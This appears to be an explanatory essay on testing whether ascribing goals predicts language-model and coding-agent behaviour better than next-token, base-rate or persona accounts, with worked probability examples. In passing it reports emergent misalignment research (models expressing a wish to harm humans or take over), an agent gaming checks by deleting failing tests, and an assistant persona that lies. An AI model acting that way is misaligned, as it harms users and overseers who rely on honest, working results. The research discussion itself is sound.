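# Testing whether goals predict a language model's behaviour better than simpler accounts do

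## What it means to predict a model by its goals

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. People tend to explain these systems as they would explain a person, saying that the chatbot wanted to please or that the agent thought the file was missing. A goal ascription is a claim that a system wants some outcome, used to explain or predict what it does. Goal ascriptions imply predictions that can turn out wrong, so experiments can at least partly settle whether they are any good.

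A coding agent asked to repair a faulty program edits a file, then runs the program's automatic tests before reporting back. One explanation is that the agent wants the program to work and believes the tests will reveal any remaining fault. Another is that the model learned from text, including records of programmers at work, in which a command to run the tests very often follows an edit. This second explanation is a next-token account, where a token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit.

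Both explanations fit the action, and both may be true, but they can lead to different predictions in other situations. Suppose the test command fails because a component is missing. Someone who credits the agent with the goal expects it to find another way to check the repair, perhaps an unusual one, while someone who relies on the next-token account expects whatever usually follows that error message. These predictions are often the same, which is much of why it is difficult to test one explanation against the other.

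The next-token account starts from the way developers make these models, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes. Developers give the model the beginning of an existing text, let it assign probabilities to what comes next, and adjust its internal numbers so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. Fine-tuning then trains the model further towards responses that human or AI raters judge to be good. To generate text, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. None of these steps requires the finished system to have goals, though it could still behave as if it had some.

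### Three stances

Most of this debate uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's vocabulary. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

The physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* uses the example of a rock sliding down a slope, whose path is easy to predict from gravity and friction. The same method would work in principle for the chess computer, but one would have to trace the electrical effects of each input through the whole machine to predict its move.

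The design stance ignores a thing's physical make-up and assumes that it will behave as designed. Someone who knows a chess program can work out its next move by following its instructions. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adds the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires going back to physics.

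The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The forecaster works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. For example, a person playing against a strong chess program looks for the program's best move and expects it to play that move. In 1971 Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. This is even more true of current chess and go programs, which get much of their strength from trained neural networks.

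Goal-based forecasts are imprecise. Dennett observes that in a typical chess position a player has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen worth considering, so the intentional stance shortens the list without always picking the move. Forecasters may also be wrong about the chess program's information or goals, or may be weaker players than the program and miss the best move. Anyone predicting a very capable language model faces this last problem too, because forecasting from a goal requires knowing what pursuing it well would look like.

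The thermostat is Dennett's minimal case of a system whose behaviour can be predicted from beliefs and desires. It switches off the boiler when it "believes" that the room has reached the "desired" temperature. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, but even these attribute too much to it, since the same device connected to other equipment could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Talk of belief adds nothing for an engineer who understands the mechanism. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that one simple mechanism explains all of a thermostat's switchings, whereas no single chemical explanation covers just the episodes in which an animal seeks food. The animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, but in every case it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it.

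Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern gives us no predictive power we lacked before. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put, so it too seems to qualify as something we can predict by its goals. But we already knew that it would do nothing, and we tailored the beliefs and desires to fit.

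That reply contains most of what a fair test needs. A goal-based predictor is any forecasting rule that derives behaviour from a supposed goal, supposed beliefs and some degree of rationality. The forecaster must fix the beliefs and desires before seeing the behaviour, so researchers score predictors on held-out data, which is behaviour they didn't use to build the predictors. The forecasts must also be more accurate than those of a baseline, a forecasting rule that uses no goals. For the lectern, the baseline "it will not move" is always right, so there is nothing left for a goal to explain.

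### Useful forecasts and real beliefs

Dennett's 1981 paper makes a stronger claim than his 1971 paper. In 1971 he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he expressly left open whether it really has them. He wrote that the calculation is the same whether we call what we ascribe "beliefs", "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". In 1981 he claimed that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

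The stronger claim is a form of interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state this as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They point out that very simple creatures might meet this condition, and that it requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. A closely related view, dispositionalism, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats the difference between a narrow version of dispositionalism and interpretationism as mainly one of emphasis.

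Dennett holds that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is a matter of fact. One objection is that his view makes belief depend on who is looking. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics, without ascribing any beliefs to us. Dennett replies that the Martians could compute the exact finger motions of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other motions would have had the same effect on the market. By the same reasoning, a complete explanation of a language model's outputs in terms of the model's internal computation would leave room for true generalisations about its goals, though this doesn't establish that there are any.

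Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske reject interpretationism outright. They hold that a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal part in the system, so good forecasts are at most evidence of belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts to language models a thought experiment by Ned Block that illustrates the disagreement. In it, a lookup table stores a model's replies to a huge set of inputs. Every goal-based forecast that was right about the model on those inputs is also right about the table, but few people would say that the table wants anything.

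A sceptic can accept every predictive result and still deny that the model has a mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their outputs literal meaning, and no forecasting score would refute them by itself. Experiments directly test the weaker claim that goal ascriptions predict behaviour. Concluding from this that the model has real beliefs and desires requires interpretationism as an extra premise.

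### Beliefs, goals and actions

Even the weaker claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe a goal on its own. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets one predict the third. An action alone fits many pairs of belief and desire. For example, the coding agent may have run the tests because it wanted a working program and doubted its repair, or it may have had no doubts and wanted to reassure the user with a list of passed tests.

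An observer can infer an animal's beliefs from what it does by reasonably guessing that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate. There is no similar list of goals for language models. One possible goal is to reduce training loss, the quantity that training minimises, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal aims to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about. A model's beliefs are also uncertain, since changing the prompt can alter what it seems to believe or make it play a role. In plain conversation, the model only talks, so an observer has no other behaviour to check its words against. If the model is an agent that edits files, the observer can compare those edits with what it says.

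In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) shows how the goal we attribute to a model affects which beliefs we attribute to it. Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 a series of questions about the novelist Balzac's wedding, ending with where a reader called Sally should travel to see the town where it took place. Someone who assumed the model believed that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, could have predicted the gist of its answers, though not their wording. Frankish attributes only one desire to the model, which is to play a "chat game" of giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation.

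Frankish concedes that it might also fit to say a language model wants to predict the next word. But to forecast its behaviour from that goal, one would have to ascribe to it extremely detailed beliefs about word sequences, which would amount to taking the design stance.

The demonstration is informal, since it relies on one transcript out of several, and in another trial the model put the wedding in Paris. The conclusion that the model has a single goal may also apply only to chatbots. Frankish credits human speakers with richer desires because their talk is embedded in so much other behaviour, and an agent that runs commands and repairs files has some of that behaviour too.

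### From a goal to a probability

Scoring a goal-based predictor requires probabilities from it, and obtaining them takes some formal definitions. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system turns what it observes into actions. For the coding agent, the observation is everything in its input so far, and the action is its next message or command. A policy can be described without mentioning goals. Goals are represented by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the system supposedly prefers.

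If the forecaster assumed perfect rationality, a single lapse would sink the ascription. The usual remedy is noisy-optimal choice, on which the system picks better options more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)), with the sum running over all available options b

Here U(a) is the utility the system expects from option a, given its beliefs, and β sets how reliably it picks the better option. When β is zero, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the best option. Economists call this rule logit choice, and machine-learning researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. Suppose the agent expects one more unit of utility from running the tests than from reporting back at once, and β = ln 4, about 1.39. Then exp(β × 1) = 4, so the odds are four to one in favour of running the tests, and the agent runs them with probability 0.8 and reports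 back at once with probability 0.2.

The same numbers show why behaviour in one situation is never enough to separate an agent's goals from its beliefs. Suppose an agent loses one unit of value by running the tests and gains V units by catching a fault, and it estimates the chance that a fault remains as p. The advantage of testing is then p × V − 1. This is 1 for an agent with p = 0.5 and V = 4. It is also 1 for an agent with p = 0.1 and V = 20, which is more confident in its repair but cares far more about faults. Both run the tests with probability 0.8, so watching a thousand repetitions would not tell them apart. If both then receive strong evidence that the chance of a fault is one in twenty, the advantage falls to −0.8 for the agent with V = 4 and to 0 for the agent with V = 20. Their forecast probabilities of testing become about 0.25 and 0.5. These forecasts assume that the agents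 believe the evidence.

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this calculation by inferring the utility function that would best explain the observed actions. An observer who sees the agent run the tests in 80 cases out of 100 can conclude that β times the difference in utility between running and not running them is about ln 4. The observer cannot tell whether the difference is 1 with β = ln 4 or 2 with β = ln 2. Reversing the signs of both β and the difference also leaves the forecasts unchanged, so an agent that reliably seeks its goal behaves the same as one that reliably acts against the opposite goal.

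Language models normally generate text using the same formula as noisy-optimal choice. The model computes a score for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, with a setting called temperature in place of 1/β. Calling the scores "utilities" and the model a noisy-optimal chooser of tokens would therefore fit its behaviour perfectly but predict nothing new. A utility function is useful only if it concerns outcomes, such as a working program, and also predicts behaviour in situations not used to fit it.

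### Do language models behave like agents with beliefs and desires?

Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and leave the question open. Some of the evidence that they do comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder, and that ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for less as responder if it had previously played the proposer. This shows that the models' choices are sensitive to earlier play, but it doesn't establish that the models have goals.

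Coding agents are better evidence because they break an objective into parts, write and debug code across several files, and try again when a plan fails. An interpretationist can naturally describe them as having beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to follow the current plan.

Goldstein and Levinstein also describe complications for that description. The user's prompt supplies the agent's goals. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent doesn't build up lasting beliefs, though this applies less when a product stores notes between sessions. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that current alignment training produces shallow, prompt-sensitive tendencies. If so, an agent's apparent goals would come from several sources, with no clear order of priority among them.

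Whether the goal came from outside the model hardly matters for prediction. A soldier's orders also come from outside, and they are a good guide to what the soldier will do. But the objection does affect the baseline. If the prompt asks for the tests to pass, anyone who has read it can predict that the agent will work on the tests, so ascribing a goal to the agent is useful only if it improves predictions of steps that the prompt never mentions.

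The threat Goldstein and Levinstein take most seriously is instability. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as taking various means to one end. They sketch two replies. The first is that each session may produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry of yesterday's session. But each agent would then leave only a short record on which to test the goal ascribed to it. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the variation, and the model sometimes says what it does not believe. This could be right, but nearly any reply can be explained as an attempt to please the user unless somebody specifies beforehand which replies would please. Goldstein and Levinstein propose putting models in game environments, changing the prompts,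 and checking whether their strategies stay the same.

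## Choosing the accounts that the goals must beat

Running a language model on the exact prompt gives the exact probability of every possible next token, and no forecast made before the token is drawn can do better on average. A mechanistic account explains a model's outputs by its internal computation, and running the whole network amounts to a complete account of this kind, so no goal ascription can be more accurate. If only accuracy counted, there would never be a reason to prefer goals, and Nozick's Martians, who could predict people from physics alone, would have no use for them either.

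A fair test compares predictors with limited information and computation. The most important decision in designing one is therefore which rival accounts to include and what information and computation each may use.

### Accuracy against cost

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) describes a toy world in which perfect prediction is possible and goals are still worth ascribing. That world is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every later state of the grid without error.

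In principle, moving shapes on this grid could form a computer that runs a chess program. An observer who recognised the chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one, whereas using only the grid's rule would mean updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The chess forecast would sometimes fail, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the computer. Dennett generally holds that physics gives better predictions than design, and design better ones than goals. He adds that the more accurate methods usually need more computation than anyone can carry out, and that their predictions apply only to one particular system.

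Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a frame of 900 dots, printed in black and white stripes with some noise. Listing the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise flips a quarter of the dots at random, an efficient code that assumes the stripes needs about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits in total, plus a few more to describe the stripes. If the noise flips half the dots, assuming the stripes saves nothing.

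Dennett then imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works much harder on each forecast. Brown may say that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones can answer that he earns as much money with it, since a quick method leaves time for more bets. Both patterns are real by Dennett's definition, and which one to use depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation the forecaster can do. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires with something more accurate. Dennett grants that a description at the level of neurons would predict more of the noise, but doubts that people would give up a handy method for one so cumbersome.

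Language models fit this argument less neatly than brains do, because it is easy to run a model again. The sensible way to find out how a model will reply to a known prompt is to run it. But forecasters usually don't know the input. Someone deciding whether to give a coding agent access to a company's files wants to know how it will behave over thousands of tasks that nobody has written yet, in which each step depends on what the files and commands returned at the previous one. The weights of the leading commercial models are also secret, so outsiders can sample the models' behaviour but cannot inspect their computation. Ascribing a goal to a model may help here because it requires only a rough description of the situation.

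Researchers can still bias such a comparison by giving the rival predictors less information. If the goal-based predictor can read the whole prompt and its rival only the first line, a win for the goal-based predictor means little. The same is true if it can learn from more past actions than its rival. Researchers therefore need to report how much information each predictor received, and ideally they would repeat the comparison with several different amounts, since the winner may change.

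Two goal ascriptions can also predict equally well. Dennett argues that two interpretations of one person might both predict well over the long run and yet disagree about crucial cases, with no deeper fact to determine which one gives the person's real beliefs. A few better predictions from one interpretation would not settle the matter, because the other may have as many elsewhere. This kind of realism is controversial, and Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, on which a system properly has a pattern only if a short program can compute the interpretation used to find the pattern in it. For a language model, this criterion would rule out a goal that fits only because the forecaster keeps adding special clauses about which outputs count as pursuing it.

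### The baselines

The table lists seven baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest, and shows what each would predict for the coding agent that has just edited a faulty program.

| Baseline | What the forecaster may use | Forecast for the agent's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The list of possible actions | All are equally likely |
| Base rates | How often the agent takes each action overall | Its most common action |
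| Table from context to action | A record of what it did in each situation | What it did last time in this exact situation |
| Supervised classifier | Many past situations, each labelled with the action that followed | The action that followed the most similar situations |
| Next-token account | Training text, or a substitute for it, and the prompt | The command that usually follows such an edit in text |
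| Literal instruction-following | The wording of the prompt | What the wording asks for and nothing more |
| Partial readings of activations | Measurements of some of the network's internal activity | The action that such activity usually precedes |

Beating chance is weak evidence for a goal, since someone who knew only that coding agents often run tests could do it too. Base rates are much harder to beat than they look. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that when language models forecast how 100 people would answer survey questions, no model did better than quoting how often 163 other people had given each answer. The models there were predicting people, but predictions based on a model's goals also have to beat base rates.

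Base rates can predict behaviour better than an ascription that seems obviously right. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that the sum was correct, then began its answer with "No". This model tends to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, so a forecaster who knew that would have predicted the answer correctly, unlike one who assumed that the model believed the sum and wanted to answer correctly. Such habits vary by model and setting. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that the part of the bias that came from the answer word itself was about three quarters smaller in Claude Opus 5 when the model reasoned at length than when it did not reason. Base rates from one setting are therefore a poor guide to another, so researchers should measure them in the setting they test.

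A table that maps contexts to actions predicts perfectly in the situations it has recorded, provided the agent always does the same thing in them, but it is useless in any other. The situations in held-out data therefore need to differ from those the forecaster has already seen. A supervised classifier can generalise to new situations because it learns which features tend to go with which action. But comparisons with it are hard to interpret, because with enough examples it might learn that the agent does whatever brings the program closer to working, which is the goal itself. If a goal-based forecast loses to such a classifier, the agent may still have the goal, since the result shows only that someone with that much data could predict the agent's actions without stating it.

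Literal instruction-following matters most as a baseline for agents, because their prompts often state the goal. If the prompt says to make all the tests pass, an agent that follows only the wording could delete the failing tests, while one that wanted a working program would keep them and fix the fault. The baseline should also cover parts of the prompt that set a role or ask for more effort, since these can change behaviour without changing what the model supposedly wants.

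The last baseline is a partial mechanistic account, which predicts behaviour from a model's internal activity without describing most of the mechanism that produces it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, used small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to predict its answer to a multiple-choice question before it had finished reasoning. A forecaster given these classifiers' outputs has information that no goal ascription contains, so for a fair comparison researchers must state whether the goal-based predictor gets them too.

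### The next-token account as a theory

Next-token prediction can compete with goals as an account of a language model's behaviour only if it is used to predict in advance which outputs are likely. People often bring it up only to dismiss talk of goals, and used that way it predicts nothing, because anything a model writes is a sequence of tokens. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived predictions from how developers train language models and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

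McCoy and colleagues take their method from the study of animals and human cognition. Some birds bury seeds and dig them up months later, so one would expect them to have good spatial memory. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, which rely on buried seeds much less. McCoy and colleagues similarly ask what problem a language model had to solve in training. They answer that it had to predict the next word of internet text, and they expect traces of this to show even when someone uses the model for arithmetic.

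The main step uses Bayes' rule. A model looking for the most probable output for a given input favours outputs for which this product is large:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term is the probability of the output as a piece of text, whatever the input. In a task with exactly one right answer, it should make no difference, because P(input | output) is zero for every other answer. But a trained network only approximates these probabilities, so P(input | output) stays slightly above zero for some wrong answers, and the last term can then lead the network to choose one of them.

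Suppose a model is decoding a sentence whose correct solution is "Well, if they don't code, so be it." The model's grasp of the cipher favours "code" over "come" by 20 to 1, but ordinary English favours "come" in that position by 1,000 to 1. Together, these give odds of 50 to 1 for "come", the wrong word.

McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this analysis. Models should do better when the correct answer is probable text, better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and somewhat better when the input is probable text. These predictions concern only which cases a model will do worse on, so they are compatible with a model doing any of the tasks well.

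The experiments used eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve: decoding two kinds of cipher, translating to and from Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, swapping articles with neighbouring words, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplying, applying a linear function and recalling birthdays. For the tests of output probability, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site as probable answers. They made less probable ones by replacing some words with unlikely words of the same length, and the least probable by shuffling the result. An older model, GPT-2, supplied the estimates of how probable each sentence was. GPT-4's accuracy fell on every task in this set:

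| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles with the preceding word | 83% | 2% |
| Joining first letters into an acronym | 76% | 67% |

The input and the answer are nearly the same text in the article-swapping task, so its result cannot cleanly separate their effects, although further experiments suggested that the answer was responsible. A separate task, encoding sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, tested the effect of the input alone. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences correctly and 11% of improbable ones.

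GPT-4's accuracy depended even more on how common the task was. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two, which people rarely use. It formed acronyms from first letters with 76% accuracy and from second letters with 3%. It sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse order 32% of the time. Sorting numbers served as a check, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order. The 13-letter shift did not fit this pattern. It is by far the most common shift in the web text that the researchers examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three.

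The most impressive forecasts were about which mistakes the models would make. The researchers changed one word in each sentence to a similar but unlikely one and encoded the result. When decoding it, both models wrote the original word more often than the correct one. GPT-4, for example, wrote "their own" instead of "their owl". When it could barely decode the cipher, it sometimes produced famous quotations, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

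A forecaster who assumed that GPT-4 wanted to decode the message and that it knew how the cipher worked would have expected it to be equally accurate on probable and improbable sentences. Assuming that the model was also bad at ciphers would have explained the number of errors but not their direction. Like Jones, the goal-based forecaster treats the errors as noise, but they have a pattern that the next-token account captures. This doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked the goal, since human proofreaders also read the word they expect instead of the one on the page, even though they want to find the mistakes.

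### How much of the effect remains

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, rewarding them for solving problems. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model of this kind. In the shift cipher, o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Both scores are far better than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was slightly wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

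The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. But its scores were so close to full marks that the tests could have missed a difference, so the researchers made two of them harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also did worse with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13, unless the answer was highly probable text. Task frequency also affected the length of o1's hidden reasoning. The model formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy but used far more tokens than with first letters.

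Nobody appears to have rerun the full set of tasks on the models of 2025 and 2026. The closest later evidence on ciphers comes from two benchmarks. *CipherBank* (2025) found that models generally decoded text better when it had a recognisable structure, and that they tended to drift from the cipher's rules towards plausible language. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared models on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is less common in training text than the shift cipher. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o, which fits the finding that reasoning reduces the effect of rarity. However, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did better still.

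Results on counting are mixed. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly in 80.3% of trials without reasoning and in 99.3% with a high level of reasoning, which left almost no errors for the next-token account to predict. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) instead lengthened lists until models lost count. Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, the median change in how far they could count was zero, even though reasoning typically used over 200 times as many tokens. One leading model counted up to 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by a section sign (§). Commas are a much more common separator, so the gap looks like sensitivity to familiar text, but it could also come from how the software splits the two lists into tokens.

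How rare a task is in the training text is now a poor guide to whether a model can do it at all. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and no training text contained the solution. The next-token account is more useful for predicting which of two hard cases a model will make more errors on, and what those errors will look like.

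The method behind the account also leads to different forecasts for newer models. In their paper on o1, McCoy and colleagues write that a full analysis has to include every kind of optimisation developers applied. If training rewarded correct answers, the method predicts that the model will tend to produce correct answers. Someone who thought the model wanted to be correct would predict the same. Separating the two explanations would require cases where the answer that training would have rewarded differs from the outcome the model supposedly wants.

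### Goals that belong to a character

Some researchers take a position between the next-token account and a plain goal ascription. They hold that the model predicts the words of a character, and that the goals belong to the character. Andreas proposed a version of this view in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots in terms of role play in 2023. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give the fullest recent statement of the view in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and much of their evidence comes from its models.

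Marks and colleagues start from what a model must do to predict text. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to work out what David knows and what he will do about it. Training on enormous amounts of such text produces a model that can simulate many characters. Later training picks out and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to ascribe beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as one does to David.

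In an ordinary conversation, the system will refuse to help with a poison whether it wants to avoid helping or is writing lines for a character who does. The forecasts differ when the conversation format is missing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally show where the user's message ends and the Assistant's reply begins. A system that wanted to help would presumably have written a poem. Claude instead continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, which is what one would expect if there was no character to write for.

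The views also differ about the effects of further training. Suppose developers train a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. An observer might conclude that the model now wants to write insecure code and expect nothing else to change. Marks and colleagues would ask what kind of character would write such code, and one answer is a malicious character. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that this kind of training led a model to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. This broad change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, as one would expect if writing it on request is not a sign of malice.

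Some of the stranger things that models write also fit a character better than a goal. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This is hard to derive from any goal a shop-running program might have, but a human shopkeeper in a story could easily say it.

Other evidence counts against a strict version of the view, on which everything outside the Assistant's own lines is neutral prediction. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user proposed to flip a coin to decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's next task. One side led to a task the model tends to prefer, such as a problem about dice, and the other to a task it tends to avoid, such as planning a mass poisoning. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model complete it. In the dice example, the model wrote the outcome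 leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the message, while the model before its later training usually gave each side about an even chance. Because the result was part of the user's message, a model that was only playing the Assistant would not be expected to favour either side. An observer who ascribed the preference to the whole system would have predicted the bias.

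Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have acquired the preference, the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text, or the model may have learned to write stories in which things go the way the Assistant likes. They attribute odd mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to an author too limited to write the character well. Any of this may be true, but a forecaster who uses the character account as a baseline has to specify in advance what the character's traits are and where they apply, just as when ascribing a goal.

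The authors are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. In one of their examples, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Only Alice would be lying, but the denial would be the same, so the denial alone can't show which one the model learned. Asking in the same message about another event of 2024 might separate them, since Alice would answer and Bob could not.

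Training by reward may also produce goals that belong to no character. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, without imitating human games. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training of this kind could make the character account less complete, though they had not noticed its predictions getting worse during 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

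### One process at two levels

Many people would say that the dispute between goals and tokens is a confusion, because both descriptions can be true of one process. In the chess player on the Life grid, for example, every cell follows the rule about its neighbours, and the whole configuration is trying to achieve checkmate. Finding out that the cells follow the rule gives no reason to doubt that the machine is playing chess. Likewise, a language model might pursue the goal of writing a working program by computing token probabilities one after another.

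The argument is right about the mechanism. As a description of what the network computes, "it predicts tokens" is true of every language model however the model behaves, so it cannot be an alternative to any claim about goals. But the same words can also mean that the model's outputs follow the statistics of its training text, which is a claim about behaviour that could be false. *Embers of Autoregression* tested this claim. McCoy and colleagues say that the network behaves much as a system that calculated the two terms in Bayes' rule would, because of the problem it learned to solve. They expressly do not say that the network calculates those terms. Their account is at the same level of description as a goal ascription, so the two can be tested against each other.

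Comparing the accounts is informative only where their predictions differ, so the test needs situations where the usual next step in text would defeat the goal. Suppose programmers who see a certain error nearly always delete a folder of temporary files and try again. In one project, the agent has read a note warning that this folder holds the only copy of the test data. A predictor that counts which commands follow which errors would predict that the agent deletes the folder. Someone who thinks the agent wants a working program and believes the note would expect it to try something else.

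If the agent spares the folder in many cases like this, the counting predictor is less accurate than the goal ascription. But a better next-token predictor might match the goal ascription. Another large language model, given the same transcript, could use the note to predict that the agent would spare the folder, since programmers who have read such a warning seldom destroy their data. It would get this right because the people who wrote its training text had goals, and predicting what they write requires some grasp of what they want. So as the next-token predictor improves, a tie with it becomes weaker evidence against the goal. The goal ascription would still be useful if it gave similar accuracy from a few sentences about what the agent wants and believes, or if it kept working in situations that people have rarely written about.

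## Scoring the predictions

To find out whether a goal ascription is as accurate as a longer rival description, or still predicts well in situations where the rival fails, researchers need a score for accuracy, a penalty for complexity and a test on unfamiliar situations. Statisticians and economists developed most of these tools to study people, so much of the evidence on how well they work comes from experiments in which people say how much lotteries are worth to them or play simple games.

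### Log loss on held-out data

The forecaster first writes down every predictor. For a goal-based predictor, this includes the supposed goal and beliefs, the list of options, and the rule that turns utilities into probabilities. Some numbers can be left open at first, such as β in noisy-optimal choice or the entries in a table that maps contexts to actions. The forecaster fits these numbers on one part of the data, then scores all the predictors on the rest.

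It is safer to put all the steps from a task in either the fitting data or the held-out data than to split them between the two. An agent takes many similar steps within one task, so if the steps are split, a table can score well just by storing the details of that task. If there are few tasks, the forecaster can use cross-validation, which means dividing them into, say, ten groups, fitting on nine, scoring on the tenth, and repeating this until every group has been scored.

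The score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the action the agent took. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. An action that was assigned probability 0.8 gives a loss of 0.32 bits, and one that was assigned 0.2 gives a loss of 2.32 bits. The loss is infinite if the assigned probability was zero, so a sensible predictor assigns every possible action a probability above zero.

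Log loss penalises overconfidence, which a count of correct guesses does not. Suppose an agent runs the tests in 80% of cases. A forecaster who always gives this a probability of 0.8 loses 0.722 bits per choice on average. One who always gives it 0.99 loses 1.34 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit lost by always giving it 0.5. But both forecasters predict that the agent will run the tests, so both guess correctly 80% of the time.

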